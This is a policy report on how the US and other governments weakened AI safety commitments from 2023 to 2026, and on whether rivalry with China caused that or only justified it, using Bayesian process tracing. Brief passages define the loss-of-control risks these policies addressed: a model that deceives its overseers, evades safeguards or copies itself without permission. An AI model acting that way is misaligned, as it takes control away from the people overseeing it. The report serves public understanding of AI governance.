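# Government retreat from AI safety commitments and the argument from competition with China, 2023 to 2026

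## What had governments committed to on AI safety by the end of 2024?

In 2023 and 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and some two dozen other countries made their first promises to guard against serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). From January 2025 several of them repealed, weakened or postponed what they had promised. Officials often argued that safety rules slow a country's own AI developers and so help a rival, usually China. Other possible explanations include party politics, pressure from AI companies, worries about economic growth and doubt about the danger. In 2026 the US government partly returned to testing AI models, while still citing competition with China. How much governments gave up depends on what they had promised by the end of 2024, and how firmly.

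Most of the promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Developers train such a model on enormous quantities of data, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Because they do not program its abilities one by one, they learn much of what it can do only by testing it. Governments worried most about misuse and loss of control. Misuse might involve a person without training using a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. Loss of control means that a model deceives its overseers, gets around its safeguards or copies itself to other machines without permission. In 2023 these fears were mainly about models a generation or two ahead.

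### The company pledges and the 2023 order

The first American step came on 21 July 2023, when President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the official fact sheet, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more firms joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

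The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight pledges by AI companies. The companies agreed to "red-team" major new models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, with particular attention to weapons, hacking and self-replication. They also agreed to guard unreleased weights against theft, share information about risks with governments and each other, reward outsiders who found flaws, and publish reports on each model's abilities and limits. The remaining pledges covered labelling AI-generated images and sound, research on bias and privacy, and using AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies meant the pledges to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Congress passed no such regulation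 in 2023 or 2024, so the pledges remained in place.

Biden went further on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It rests on powers that Congress has already granted, needs no vote, and lasts until a president cancels it. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of the order, fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Its eight guiding principles cover labour rights, discrimination, consumer protection and privacy as well as security, and much of the order is unrelated to weapons or runaway models.

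The part that touched frontier developers directly is short. It relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over private industry for the sake of national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that is very good (or that someone could easily make very good) at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples it gives are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to tell the government about:

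- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and what security surrounded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

That definition is hard to apply in advance because a model's abilities show only after training, so the order also included a provisional test that companies could apply beforehand. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. For clusters, the threshold was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second and a minimum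 network speed.

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Clusters usually run well below their maximum, so a month is more realistic. Such a cluster would have held roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the best then on sale. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold for models. Almost certainly, then, no model on the market in October 2023 had crossed that threshold, and only a handful of companies could hope to do so soon.

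The provision also only required companies to report. It gave officials no power to block a training run or a release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, a company only had to describe whatever tests it had chosen to run on a few named dangers, such as bioweapons and self-replication. Any later claim that the order was slowing American AI would need to rest on a more burdensome requirement than this one.

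Most of the other security provisions gave agencies tasks with deadlines. NIST had 270 days to produce its guidance, along with benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for checking whether models could assist with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies with authority over critical infrastructure had to assess, within 90 days and then every year, how AI might expose it to failure or attack. The Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate NIST's existing risk framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. Officials would then take steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory, which made this one of the few provisions that could turn voluntary guidance into rules.

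### Two institutes without legal powers

In early November 2023, the U.S. and British governments each set up a body to test AI models. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce presented the American institute (AISI) as the president's creation. It was placed inside NIST to support the department's work under the new executive order. AISI would develop standards and evaluate the most advanced models, but it needed developers' consent to access them. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding with no legal force, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

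Britain deliberately chose testing over legislation. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood, and pointed instead to the £100 million he had put into a government taskforce. A week later the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says the institute would examine new models before and after release for risks from bias to the "unlikely but extreme" possibility of humanity losing control of AI. This testing relied on developers' goodwill, which proved a weakness within months. Four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety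 commitments*.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Sunak launched the institute at the end of a summit at Bletchley Park. On the opening day, 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU had agreed a joint declaration, and the UK government (2023) highlighted the United States and China among them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. The signatories resolved to identify shared risks, support a network of scientific research and build policies suited to those risks. They accepted that national approaches might differ, and none promised a particular law, test or threshold.

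China's signature was a diplomatic achievement. China had joined other countries in saying that frontier AI was dangerous, but it stayed out of the group that planned specific action. The next day a smaller group of governments and companies issued a statement on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration at the follow-up summit in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a broader statement. China attended in person and joined the discussions, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory.

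The ministers at Seoul were more specific than the leaders at Bletchley. Their statement, in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two AI abilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or unauthorised self-copying. The ministers planned to work out with companies and researchers the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in France in early 2025.

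Sixteen companies made a parallel promise in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* stressed that one of them was Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer. Each company would publish a safety framework before the French summit, setting thresholds for intolerable risk and explaining how it would stay below them. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). On paper this was the strongest commitment of the period, since neither the 2023 order nor the Bletchley text required a company to stop under any circumstances. The companies set their own thresholds, however, and nobody could penalise a firm that set none. As of December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a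 survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed only ten of the original sixteen among the companies with published policies. Zhipu.ai, IBM and France's Mistral were among the six missing.

### The European timetable, and what could bind whom

Only the European Union had put duties on frontier developers into a comprehensive statute. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations were to arrive in stages, and no AI company had to comply with any of them by the end of the year. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, were to apply from 2 February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models would take on duties from 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. The heaviest of these duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations,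 a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must test the models adversarially, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, would also begin on that date, and the rules for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law would follow on 2 August 2027.

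The commitments differed a great deal in how hard they were to undo.

| Commitment | Legal force at the end of 2024 | What it would take to end it |
|---|---|---|
| US company pledges, July 2023 | Voluntary | A company's own decision |
| The 2023 order | Binding on agencies and, for reports, on companies | A president's signature |
| US and UK safety institutes | Government bodies; testing by consent | A decision by the government of the day |
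| Bletchley and Seoul texts | Political statements | A government's loss of interest |
| Seoul company commitments | Voluntary | A company's own decision |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, duties still to come | New legislation by Parliament and Council |

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed another order, which called for a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025). The deadlines in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, could be changed only through the full legislative process, which is public and takes months at best.

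### Rivalry with China was already policy

Washington already saw AI as a contest with China when governments made these commitments. On 7 October 2022, more than a year before the 2023 order, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out the measures. Exporters needed a licence to send China high-end chips, parts for supercomputers or equipment for advanced chip factories, with a presumption of denial if a Chinese company owned the factory. Americans also needed a licence to help any advanced chip factory in China make its chips. The department justified the controls by citing weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision-making and China's surveillance of its own citizens. One official also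 cited Beijing's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

The section of the 2023 executive order that required safety reports also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

The fullest statement came a year later, on 24 October 2024, in a memorandum that the 2023 order had called for, as the think tank CSIS noted in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden warned that without quick and responsible action the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", who might soon invest more in research than American developers could match without government support. Most of his measures were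 meant to help the country compete: easier visas for foreign experts, faster permits for data centres and power lines, and better protection against espionage. The memorandum also made AISI the main government contact for voluntary testing of frontier models, and required the National Security Agency and the Energy Department to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. Biden called testing infrastructure essential to "preserving United States AI leadership" because, in his view, the United States had long led in technology partly by writing the tests and standards that made others willing to adopt it.

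So the Biden administration feared China's progress, and acted on that fear at some cost to American chipmakers, but saw no need to choose between competing and testing. That position was easy to hold while the demands on developers were so light, and would have been much harder to hold under a licensing system with power to block releases. It was also largely untried, because every deadline the memorandum set for new testing work fell after Biden left office. AISI, for example, had until 22 April 2025 to seek pre-release tests of at least two frontier models.

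## How can one tell whether rivalry caused a policy change or only justified it?

US officials feared China's progress in AI both under Biden, who issued the 2023 executive order on AI, and under Trump, who revoked it. Rivalry alone therefore cannot explain why the two presidents acted differently. It may explain part of the difference if Trump's officials thought the race was closer than Biden's officials did, or were more convinced that safety rules slow American companies. They may also have wanted the rules gone for other reasons and cited China because they found it the most persuasive argument, and their public statements would be much the same in either case.

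### How far a government has retreated

A government retreats when it repeals, weakens, delays or refuses a safety commitment that it had made or was preparing. The mildest retreat is renaming an institution, as Washington did with its AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Staff and companies may take the new name as a sign of the government's new priorities, but the renaming doesn't stop any tests. Refusing a joint pledge, as happened at the 2025 Paris summit, goes further, although such pledges are rarely legally binding. Delaying a law leaves the duty in the statute but lets companies ignore it for months or years, while repealing the duty frees them from it immediately.

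This ranking follows legal form, but the practical loss depends on which tests, reports and deadlines actually stopped. Ending the light reporting duty in the 2023 order might matter less than postponing a European law backed by fines. Renaming an institute and losing half its staff is a larger retreat than only renaming it.

Defenders of some of these changes reject the word "retreat" because, in their view, governments removed excessive regulation and left the work on severe dangers intact. They have a point about Biden's 2023 order, much of which had nothing to do with severe dangers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* usefully distinguishes "AI safety", meaning long-term concerns such as hostile superintelligence, from "AI ethics", meaning concerns such as bias or intellectual property. A president could drop every provision on bias without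 weakening any test for bioweapons, and that would not be a retreat from safety. But Biden's order contained both kinds of provision, and revoking it cancelled them all. The defence holds only if agencies continued the safety work under some other authority, which one has to check provision by provision.

### What rivalry can do, and what else might have done it

Rivalry caused a policy change if the government would not have made the change without its concern about China. Rivalry contributed if officials already favoured the change but concern about China led them to act sooner or go further, or helped them win over doubters. It was only a justification if they would have done exactly the same without that concern and defended it differently.

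Many real decisions probably belong in the middle category, whose borders are vague. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, faced the same difficulty with presidents who won office on protectionist promises and then broke them. The presidents may have thought free trade was better for voters, or hoped to enrich themselves. Fairfield and Charman set up five hypotheses, ranging from mainly one motive through an equal mix to mainly the other. They concede that the exact boundary between "mostly" and "predominantly" is hard to define.

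Five other explanations compete with rivalry, and each would leave different traces:

- Partisan reversal: a new government undoes its predecessor's work because of whose work it was. One would expect early promises of repeal, and the repeal of many unrelated measures at the same time.
- Objections to "censorship" and "ideological bias": critics see rules on bias or misinformation as a way to build political views into AI models. Their attacks should fall on those provisions more than on weapons tests.
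- Industry pressure: companies want fewer duties. The changes should match their requests, perhaps down to the wording.
- Worry about growth: officials fear that rules drive away investment. Countries with no hope of leading in AI should then loosen their rules too.
- Disbelief in the risks: officials who think dangerous AI is far off see little to lose. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

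Several of these explanations often apply to the same person. An investor who joins the government may sincerely fear China, doubt the risks of AI and have friends who would profit from looser rules. Jacobs (2013) explains in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* that such overlap is common because voters and leaders pick officials who already share their aims, so an official's beliefs and interests tend to favor the same policies.

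### Judging causes in a single case

Nobody can observe what would have happened in January 2025 without the rivalry with China, so social scientists use process tracing. They look within a single case for the evidence that each explanation would have left, such as drafts, letters, meetings and the order of events.

*Process Tracing with Bayes* (Bennett, 2014) describes several kinds of test for an explanation. Failing a "hoop test" counts heavily against the explanation, but passing does little to confirm it. For example, if rivalry caused a repeal, the people who decided on it must have worried about China beforehand. Finding that they did is weak evidence, because many people worried about China and repealed nothing. "Smoking gun" evidence strongly supports an explanation, though its absence means little. An example would be minutes showing that a president who had meant to keep a safety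 rule gave it up after a briefing on Chinese models.

Bennett gives a numerical example of a smoking gun. Suppose a researcher is 40% confident in an explanation, and that certain evidence has a 20% chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Finding the evidence raises the researcher's confidence to 73%, while failing to find it lowers it only to 36%.

The strength of evidence for an explanation depends on how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, divided by how likely it would be if an alternative were true. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't favor either explanation. If it is below 1, the evidence counts against the explanation, even when consistent with it, because it fits the alternative better.

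Public statements need particular care. Fairfield and Charman treat a statement as evidence that a particular person said a particular thing, and consider how likely that person was to say it under each explanation. They imagine an adviser who tells an interviewer that a pension reform passed because the president won over the public. An honest adviser would say this if it were true, but the adviser might well say the same if the president's staff had bribed legislators.

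American politicians cite China on both sides of almost every debate about AI policy. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, quoted in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". According to Abiri, Republicans use this goal to warn against overregulation, while Democrats argue that well-designed guardrails help innovation. Such appeals began before the retreat. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as a common theme of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, where one company head agreed that something had to be done but warned against copying China's regulations. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you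 can get it done". If she is right, officials would cite China whatever their motives, so the fact that they cite it is almost no evidence of whether rivalry caused a policy change or only justified it.

### Five tests for the rivalry explanation

Jacobs examines how to tell whether an idea shaped a decision or merely served as a "hook" for something politicians wanted anyway. His methods, combined with comparison between countries, give five tests for AI policy: timing, stated reasons, who pressed for the change, consistency with other China policies, and comparison with other governments.

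Timing is the easiest evidence to check. Concern about China must come before the decision, which may be made long before it is announced. Jacobs identifies when an option dropped out of consideration, then examines the motives of those involved up to that point. In the 1920s British ministers designed a public pension scheme backed by a savings fund. A committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they did not trust future politicians to leave the money alone, and no one appears to have proposed it again. A scheme without a fund was also easier to sell to voters, but the civil servants who rejected the fund were not seeking votes. In American AI policy, Trump revoked the 2023 order on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His adviser David Sacks later cited R1 to defend the repeal, according to Transformer, but R1 can hardly have prompted it, though older fears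 of China could have. Timing can also mislead when people act in anticipation, as when civil servants drop a plan they expect ministers to reject.

Officials' stated reasons are better evidence of their motives when given in private or before there was a decision to defend. Katagiri and Min make a related argument about crises between states in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, where they conclude that private messages are a more precise channel than scholars have assumed. Jacobs cites a study of the Vietnam War, based on minutes and letters, in which American officials repeatedly brought up Munich and Korea in private. He adds that private statements can also mislead, because officials try to win over colleagues and decide what goes into the record. A lack of evidence is informative only where the record is fairly complete, and most internal papers from 2025 and 2026 are still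 closed.

Even when officials sincerely worry about China in private, that does not prove the worry caused a policy change. According to Transformer, reporters from the news site Axios wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials had come back to China. Those officials were plainly worried, yet they still wrote safety rules. To show that rivalry caused a retreat, one needs evidence that officials considered the specific rule and concluded that competition with China required dropping it.

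The third test is who pressed for the change. Jacobs describes research on Soviet and Russian military interventions, from which the army stood to gain money and influence. Yet veterans of the failed campaign in Afghanistan were among the military's fiercest opponents of the war in Chechnya, so experience explains their position better than interest does. For AI, one can compare how much of the pressure came from companies that a rule would burden and how much came from defence or intelligence officials who would gain nothing from its repeal. If most of it came from the companies, industry pressure becomes a more likely cause of the change.

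Critics cited by He and Heeks say that talk of an "AI cold war" serves the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors. Transformer traces technology companies' use of the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work on facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed think tanks that it credits with shaping Biden's China policy, so it is not a neutral observer. People who profit from an argument may still believe it, but because they profit, they would probably make it whether or not it was sound.

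One test is consistency, since a real motive should also affect decisions that require a sacrifice. Jacobs imagines someone who defends a welfare programme on grounds of equality while drawing benefits from it, and suggests checking whether the same person supports redistribution that brings no personal gain. A government that drops safety rules to stay ahead of China should likewise accept some losses to hold China back, above all by restricting sales of advanced chips. But selling chips to China can also be part of competing with it if, as David Sacks has argued, America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack". One therefore has to establish what officials meant by winning before looking at what they sold, because otherwise almost any policy would pass the test.

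The last test is to compare governments in different positions. If countries with no prospect of leading in AI relaxed their rules at the same time as Washington, something other than the contest for the lead was probably a cause, perhaps worry about growth. The Biden administration allows the opposite comparison, since it faced much the same rivalry and dealt with the same companies but had a different policy. These comparisons are always imperfect because governments influence one another. For instance, if European governments retreated under American pressure, rivalry with China could be an indirect cause even if no European minister had thought about it.

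### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a government has repealed a safety rule, and an observer starts at even odds, giving a 50% chance that rivalry with China caused the repeal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then works like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if rivalry was the cause ÷ chance of it if rivalry was not the cause)

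Suppose an official defends the repeal of an AI safety policy by citing China. An observer puts the chance of hearing this defense at 0.95 if rivalry caused the repeal and at 0.80 if it did not, because officials cite China so readily. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so the defense raises the observer's probability that rivalry was the cause from 50% to only about 54%.

The observer then learns that the governing party had promised the repeal well before the election, for other reasons. Such a promise is less likely if rivalry was the cause (0.30) than if it was not (0.70). Multiplying the earlier odds of 1.19 to 1 by 0.30 ÷ 0.70 gives odds of about 0.51 to 1, or a probability of about 34% that rivalry was the cause.

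Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-ten logarithm of the ratio. The early promise then counts about 3.7 decibels against rivalry, and the official's statement about 0.7 in its favour. The statistician I. J. Good, whom they follow, thought that people cannot reliably judge differences smaller than one decibel. By that standard, people could not reliably distinguish the official's statement from no evidence at all.

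Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, among governments with the same motive, those that made an early promise are just as likely to cite China as those that did not. That may be false, because a party that has already campaigned on other reasons might have less need to cite China. If the chance of its officials citing China when rivalry was not the cause were 0.60 instead of 0.80, the final probability would be about 40%. The example also groups "added weight" and "public reason only" under "not the cause", although an observer might well expect different evidence from each.

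Fairfield and Charman admit that such figures are partly arbitrary, and other scholars have questioned whether the method is worth the effort. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield 2021) responds to these doubts. One benefit of the method is that it shows where two people disagree. For example, someone who believes that a party driven by rivalry could easily have campaigned on other grounds might raise the 0.30 to 0.60, which would bring the result back to about 50%.

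## Why was the 2023 US executive order revoked?

Donald Trump campaigned on cancelling the 2023 order from 2 December 2023, 33 days after President Biden signed it, when he spoke at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa (Barton, 2023, *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*). According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he accused Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, of using AI to censor political speech. He promised that on his first day back in office he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

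That complaint had little to do with the order's short section on frontier AI, which made developers report their training runs and safety tests to the government. But Trump promised to cancel the whole order.

### From the platform to the repeal

By the summer of 2024, Republicans also objected to the order on ideological grounds. The Republican Party (2024) adopted a platform on 8 July that promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ...". Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The pledge appears in the platform's chapter on the economy.

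Republicans addressed China two chapters later, under trade, where they promised to revoke its favourable trade status, phase out imports of essential goods and stop Chinese purchases of American property and industries. They did not connect this with AI. A platform is a short document written for voters, so the omission is only modest evidence of what its drafters thought. Still, they had strong reason to attack Biden as weak on China, and on AI they attacked him as left-wing and bad for business instead.

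Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, found Trump's pledge to cancel the order unsurprising. In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he blames Biden for acting alone, which he says "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing support in both parties for legislation. If he is right, a Republican successor would have been tempted to cancel the order whatever it required of frontier developers, because it was so plainly Biden's own work.

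Trump's allies were meanwhile drafting a replacement order. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) described plans to launch large military technology projects, protect AI from foreign adversaries and immediately review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". The newspaper expected the plan to favour Silicon Valley investors, who were then backing Trump in growing numbers.

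Trump kept his promise on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to the White House. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single list. The AI order is number 59, between one on covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the opening statement of purpose, Trump accuses the previous administration of promoting "diversity, equity, and inclusion", opening the borders and burdening businesses with climate rules, but he gives no reason specific to AI.

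Trump gave reasons three days after the revocation, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The order describes existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also sets a national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, but it doesn't name any rivals.

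The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet published the same day as Trump's new AI order, gives the fullest official explanation. Officials wrote that Trump was "fulfilling his promise" to end "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI, and that Biden's requirements would "stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership". Those last words come close to the race argument, the claim that safety rules slow a country's developers and so help a rival. The fact sheet also says the new order revoked Biden's, but Trump had revoked it three days earlier, so even these reasons were published after the decision.

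The January 2025 order called for a plan within 180 days, and on 23 July the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). The science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting as national security adviser, signed the plan, which opens by declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

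America's AI Action Plan explains the repeal twice. The introduction quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris that onerous regulation would protect established companies and paralyse a promising technology. It then says "that is why" Trump rescinded Biden's "dangerous actions on day one", although Vance gave the speech three weeks after the repeal. The chapter on regulation makes a more modest complaint, that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which concerns rules that might have followed rather than burdens companies already bore. China comes up in other chapters, in connection with censorship by Chinese models, the growth of China's power grid and Chinese influence on international standards. The plan clearly treats China as the main rival, but it does not give China as the reason for the repeal.

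### DeepSeek's R1 and a reason found afterwards

On the day of the repeal, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", a similar American model, and let anyone download and reuse it for free. The Washington Times (2025) noted the coincidence the next day, but most investors and politicians took about a week to react.

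On Monday 27 January the news wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares. Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries", according to Meyer (2025) in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. As the title suggests, Meyer thought the model had caught the administration unprepared, which would be odd if officials had just repealed a major policy because of it. Trump was also fairly relaxed. Asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he answered "No" and called it "a very good development", because AI would cost less than expected (Internet Governance Project, 2025). A president may have good reasons to sound calm, so his calm response counts only slightly against the rivalry explanation.

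That same Monday, Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump was "right to rescind the Biden EO", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that the answer was "obviously not". Meyer pointed out that China, where DeepSeek built R1, had in fact recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. DeepSeek's American competitors had faced little more than a reporting requirement.

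The post is weak evidence of why Trump acted, because R1 had not been released publicly when he made his promise or when his party adopted it. Grant's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* dates DeepSeek's release to 10 January, ten days before the company's own date for R1, but that is still more than a year after the Cedar Rapids rally. Even she describes the repeal as fulfilling a campaign pledge.

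Officials defending a decision also search the week's news for support, so Sacks's post citing R1 is weak evidence that fear of China caused the repeal. If R1 had failed, he could have presented it as proof that free American companies beat state-directed Chinese ones. Suppose he was 95% likely to cite R1 if fear of China had caused the repeal, and 90% likely if it had not. An observer who began at even odds should then put the probability that fear of China was the cause at about 51%. The post does show which argument Sacks expected to persuade people in late January 2025, which is useful for understanding the policies that came next.

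Trump and his allies changed their reasons for revoking the order several times in the twenty months between the first pledge and the Action Plan, but the decision to revoke it stayed the same.

| Date | Occasion | Complaint about the 2023 order | Is China named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Trump's rally in Cedar Rapids | Censorship | Not in the reported remarks |
| 8 July 2024 | Republican platform | Hinders innovation, imposes left-wing ideas | Only in a separate passage on trade |
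| 20 January 2025 | Revocation | None specific to AI | No |
| 23 January 2025 | January 2025 order and fact sheet | Burdens on companies, government control, ideological bias | No |
| 27 January 2025 | Sacks's post about R1 | Held back American companies alone | Yes, as a reason for the repeal |
| 23 July 2025 | Action Plan | Foreshadowed onerous regulation | Yes, but on other subjects |

### What the repeal ended

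The main legal effect of the revocation was to end a reporting requirement. AI developers no longer had to give the government the results of their safety tests, as the law firm Davis Polk explained in *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*. The January 2025 order did not replace that requirement. Older laws on discrimination, employment and consumer protection still applied to AI, but they were not designed to reveal whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Biden's order had also required yearly assessments of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure, and the revocation ended that requirement too.

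Agencies had already finished much of the rest. By the end of 2024 the Biden administration reported that agencies had met all their goals except a few with 2025 deadlines, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). The results included a final rule applying non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes (Defense One, 2024) and two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. The March 2024 memorandum set out how agencies should manage the risks of their own AI systems, for example in deciding on government benefits, and the October one covered how agencies buy AI. Revoking the 2023 order did not automatically cancel any of these, though it left their future uncertain.

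Several related measures were not on Trump's list of 78:

- Two orders that Biden signed in January 2025, one on building data centres and one on cybersecurity, were still in force when Wiley wrote two days after the repeal. Trump amended the cybersecurity order in June.
- Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which gave AISI and other agencies their testing tasks, also escaped immediate cancellation. Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.
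- The national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, declared in 2015, continued. Biden's AI order had amended the order behind it, and in March 2025 Trump assured Congress that the emergency "remains in effect", in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

The January 2025 order required Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the goal of dominance. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed, granting every available exemption until they could do so. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda.

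Eric Gastfriend of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump revoked the order. Roll Call (2025) reported that companies in fields from health care to recruitment were unsure how to proceed during the six-month wait for a plan.

The review's clearest lasting product was a new pair of OMB memoranda in 2025, which the Action Plan praises for "reducing onerous rules" on how agencies use AI. Under the old guidance, agencies had to stop using AI tools unless they could show that the tools were not harming the public. That requirement mattered to people applying for benefits but did not affect how fast OpenAI or Anthropic could train a model. The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It kept government tests of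 frontier models for weapons and hacking risks, to be carried out "in partnership with" developers.

The people who argued that the repeal left the work on severe dangers intact were partly right. Officials made their deepest cuts to the provisions on bias and misinformation, and they intended to continue testing. But they gave up the government's only legal right to the results of companies' own tests, so they then had to rely on what companies chose to share.

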